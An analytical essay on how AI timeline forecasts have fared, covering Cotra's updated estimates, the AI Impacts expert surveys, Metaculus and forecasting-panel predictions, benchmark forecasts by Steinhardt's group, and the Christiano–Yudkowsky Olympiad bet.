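Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from the human brain, gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra explained in a 2021 podcast that by "transformative" she meant AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Two years after the report, Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she worked out what that implied about the evidence:

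(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

So she treated everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

Most of this shift came from thinking. Her most important reason was that she now required less of transformative AI. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a scientist can do from a computer, but she now believed that automating most AI research would be enough. If an AI scientist of the kind she first pictured is ten years of human work away, and AIs that do AI research speed that work up tenfold, it is one year away. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback, so she expected that training an AI to do it would need less computation.

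Another reason was that she had mistakenly overestimated the price of computation in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She expected the amount of computation a dollar could buy to double every two and a half years, so the correction equaled about eight years of progress in hardware prices. Her final date moved by less than that because budgets were also growing and algorithms were improving.

New results counted for less in Cotra's forecast. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already considered that 80% likely. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts, though she wasn't sure how much weight to give this. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* attributes about one and a half of her four main reasons to GPT being more impressive than she expected. She did not regard few-shot prompting as much evidence that models could learn new skills efficiently, because a model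 that already knows English and French has little to learn from two example translations. A bilingual person shown the same examples would immediately know to translate the next sentence.

Cotra's ten-year shift is therefore a poor measure of what the milestones showed, because it includes the effects of a corrected price and a new definition. Well-informed people also disagreed widely after seeing the same public results. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI gave a median of 4 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, Cotra gave 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40.

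### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 published machine learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. It repeated the survey with the same wording in the summer of 2022. Alexander compared the answers with what had happened by 2023, and admitted that some of the grading was subjective.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | When it happened |
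|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after only about 50,000 games | 2024 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
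| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 group did well. Six milestones came earlier than its median forecast and six came later, and only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside its 90% range. The 2022 group did badly, with nine milestones coming earlier than its median forecast, none later, and eight of the nine outside its range. It expected the poker milestone in 2027, though a program had already reached it in 2019.

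Respondents may have been confused by questions about things AI could already do. But ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. Since one product reached all five, this was closer to one large surprise than five separate ones.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible. Someone who always says six years looks prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. Between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between no shift, as expected if respondents had kept to the same dates, and the six-year shift expected if they had repeated the same number of years.

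The table also shows some real changes of mind. After AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to learn Go, researchers added several years to their forecast for an AI learning it from 50,000 games, which seems sensible. They brought their forecast for the mathematics milestone forward by 29 years. The new date was still too late if Gowers is right that an AI system's proof had met the standard of the best journals by 2026.

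Answers to the headline question depend heavily on its wording. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When it asked about several occupations and then about all of them, the median answer was 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, but the 77-year gap between their answers is larger than any change a milestone has produced. *The case for AGI by 2030* reports a similar gap in a later survey, in which experts gave a 25% chance of AI beating people at all tasks by 2032 but put the automation of all jobs much later. They may have expected people to keep wanting human priests and artists, but more likely most hadn't thought much about it.

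### Metaculus and the forecasting panels

Metaculus has two popular questions on general AI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices. The harder one also requires the system to show expert knowledge, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set.

The forecast date for the easier question began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then gradually rose by about 15 years before falling sharply in April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a larger language model that confirmed the existing scaling laws. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Users eventually forecast dates even earlier than 2033, so by their own later judgement their first reaction to GPT-3 was about right and they were wrong to reverse it. Alexander, however, concludes that they overreacted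 to GPT-3.

80,000 Hours' *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought* reports that Metaculus's median forecast for AGI fell by 15 years in 2022, from 2055 to 2040. It still fell by 11 years when the site gave more weight to people with better records, so the shift was not confined to casual users. An informal poll of people interested in AI safety suggested that their forecasts had moved by only 2 to 5 years. They already expected AI sooner, so the same results should have surprised them less. Kokotajlo gave another explanation for these jumps, that big announcements make people reconsider old arguments. He had not updated his own Metaculus forecast for about two years, and when he did, it was mostly because he had built better models of the problem.

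By 2026 the forecast date for the easier question was moving later, even as AI systems were saturating one benchmark after another. In July, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question. The rules, which require an AI to pass several tests, may be part of the reason. One of the site's top forecasters had said in 2022 that he worried less about whether an AI could pass them all than about whether anyone would give it the tests.

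A forecaster's median date also moves later when nothing happens. An event that is equally likely in every month, as with the 20-sided die, looks just as far away after a year of waiting, so its median date becomes a year later. If the date moves by less than that, the forecaster has become more optimistic about the rate of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave much later dates for a much harder target. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, defined AGI as better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Because the median year marks the halfway point of that 80%,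 the experts' answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Nobody can check these dates yet, but forecasts of benchmark results can be checked soon after they are made. In August 2021, Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June up to 2025.

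| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH had been about 7%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was aggressive. Google's Minerva passed 50% on the day the first forecasts came due, so the forecasters would have looked much better had it appeared a day later. Low pay does not fully explain the error, because a group with a strong record, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by 2026. Progress was slower than expected only on CIFAR-10, the benchmark that measured resistance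 to misleading inputs.

Forecasters improved after this. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the second year's results with predictions Steinhardt had registered. The results were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his median forecast for that benchmark, and 86.4% on MMLU, somewhat above his median. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. In a separate tournament, superforecasters had at first given only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, and it passed that level a year early. The AI researchers in the tournament did better. Steinhardt had previously thought researchers were worse than forecasters, but he had based that view on their informal remarks rather than on written numerical forecasts like those in the tournament.

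Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Two benchmarks are too few to show that anyone has mastered this kind of forecasting.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. One of the mid-January predictions discussed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), about METR's time horizon, was clearly too low by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a shift from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress.

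Some people instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. It scores the first as false and the second as mostly false.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement that events would settle. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, describes their bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's Olympiad and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI. Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano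 also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and a rule for identifying that problem, but Yudkowsky did not bet on it.

AlphaProof fell one point short of gold in 2024, but a gold score would not have settled the bet because the system ran far past the contestants' time limit. In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a post that Willison quotes, that an unreleased language model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Google announced a gold-medal score the same month.

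Yudkowsky won by the terms he and Christiano had settled on, although OpenAI's model did not meet the strict rules of the Grand Challenge. Those rules required a system that was public before the contest and wrote its proofs in Lean, and the model met neither condition. But Yudkowsky had rejected the first condition in the original discussion, and a trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano would accept proofs in ordinary language. Some people on the market were also confused about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, but this did not matter because the result came from the contest problems. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it. The model missed the sixth problem, so the result did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

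Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2. In bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds, the possible results were worth

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky for a gold medal

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano for none

Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view with a probability of two-thirds, if this bet is all they go on. Even that probably overstates it, because neither man had thought about the question for long. Before the result, such a bet promised to reveal even less. If 16% was the right probability, the average gain for Yudkowsky was

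0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

It would take nearly 90 independent bets of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 (about 4.3 bits of evidence) that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster.

Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his other views. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would go from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. For the first to be consistent with his 8%, no gold medal should have lowered the 25% to

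(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 23.7%

a change so small that few people would have noticed it. This is how a forecaster should treat a long shot, and it is a good reason not to be impressed when somebody's timeline barely moves after an AI fails at something very hard.

The outcome is only weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in general. Christiano pointed out beforehand that theorem proving had attracted little investment, had no trend to extrapolate and mattered little to the economy, so a surprise there would not contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He still planned to give more weight to a sudden takeoff if an AI won, since that would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. Other people gave higher forecasts than either man for simpler reasons. One commenter gave 30% on the intuition that the task was easier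 than most people thought. The winning system was a language model, and Yudkowsky had expected less from language models than Christiano had.

### Too little or too much

On benchmarks, forecasters have mostly adjusted their forecasts too little. They underestimated progress in 2021, in the 2022 survey and again in early 2026, whereas people who adjusted properly would have overestimated it about as often. Forecasts of general AI are harder to judge because nobody knows when it will arrive, but the reversals on Metaculus suggest that users were reacting to the mood as well as to evidence.

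Cotra noticed pressure on herself both to update slowly and to shorten her timelines. A large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. But she constantly heard from people who thought her timelines were too long and hardly ever from people who thought they were too short, even though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have held the latter view.

Underestimating benchmarks does not prove that dates for transformative AI are too late. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI needs two things: skill at well-defined problems, and the ability to carry out long projects whose results are hard to check. The forecaster gives each a 50% chance by 2040 and treats them as independent, so the chance of both is

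0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the first ability arrives in 2026, the chance rises sharply, to 50%. After that, further records on well-defined problems can't raise it, because it depends only on the second ability. A forecaster who had always thought the first would be easy should barely change their estimate. Forecasters have also asked mostly about tasks with a clear score, and the surveys' questions about laundry and Angry Birds show that success on some tasks is a poor predictor of success on others. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the order in which experts expected milestones to arrive and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

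Forecast dates for transformative AI may be too early for reasons that no benchmark measures. Cotra's 2020 model, for example, left out the possibility that government action or other outside events would halt research.

People who cite a missing ability as a reason to expect longer timelines are more convincing if they named that obstacle in advance and revised their forecasts once it was overcome. In 2020 Irpan thought the most likely flaw in his case for short timelines was that learning from unlabelled data might work much less well outside language. By 2024 the same kind of model could handle images and audio, and he had moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance forward by seven years.
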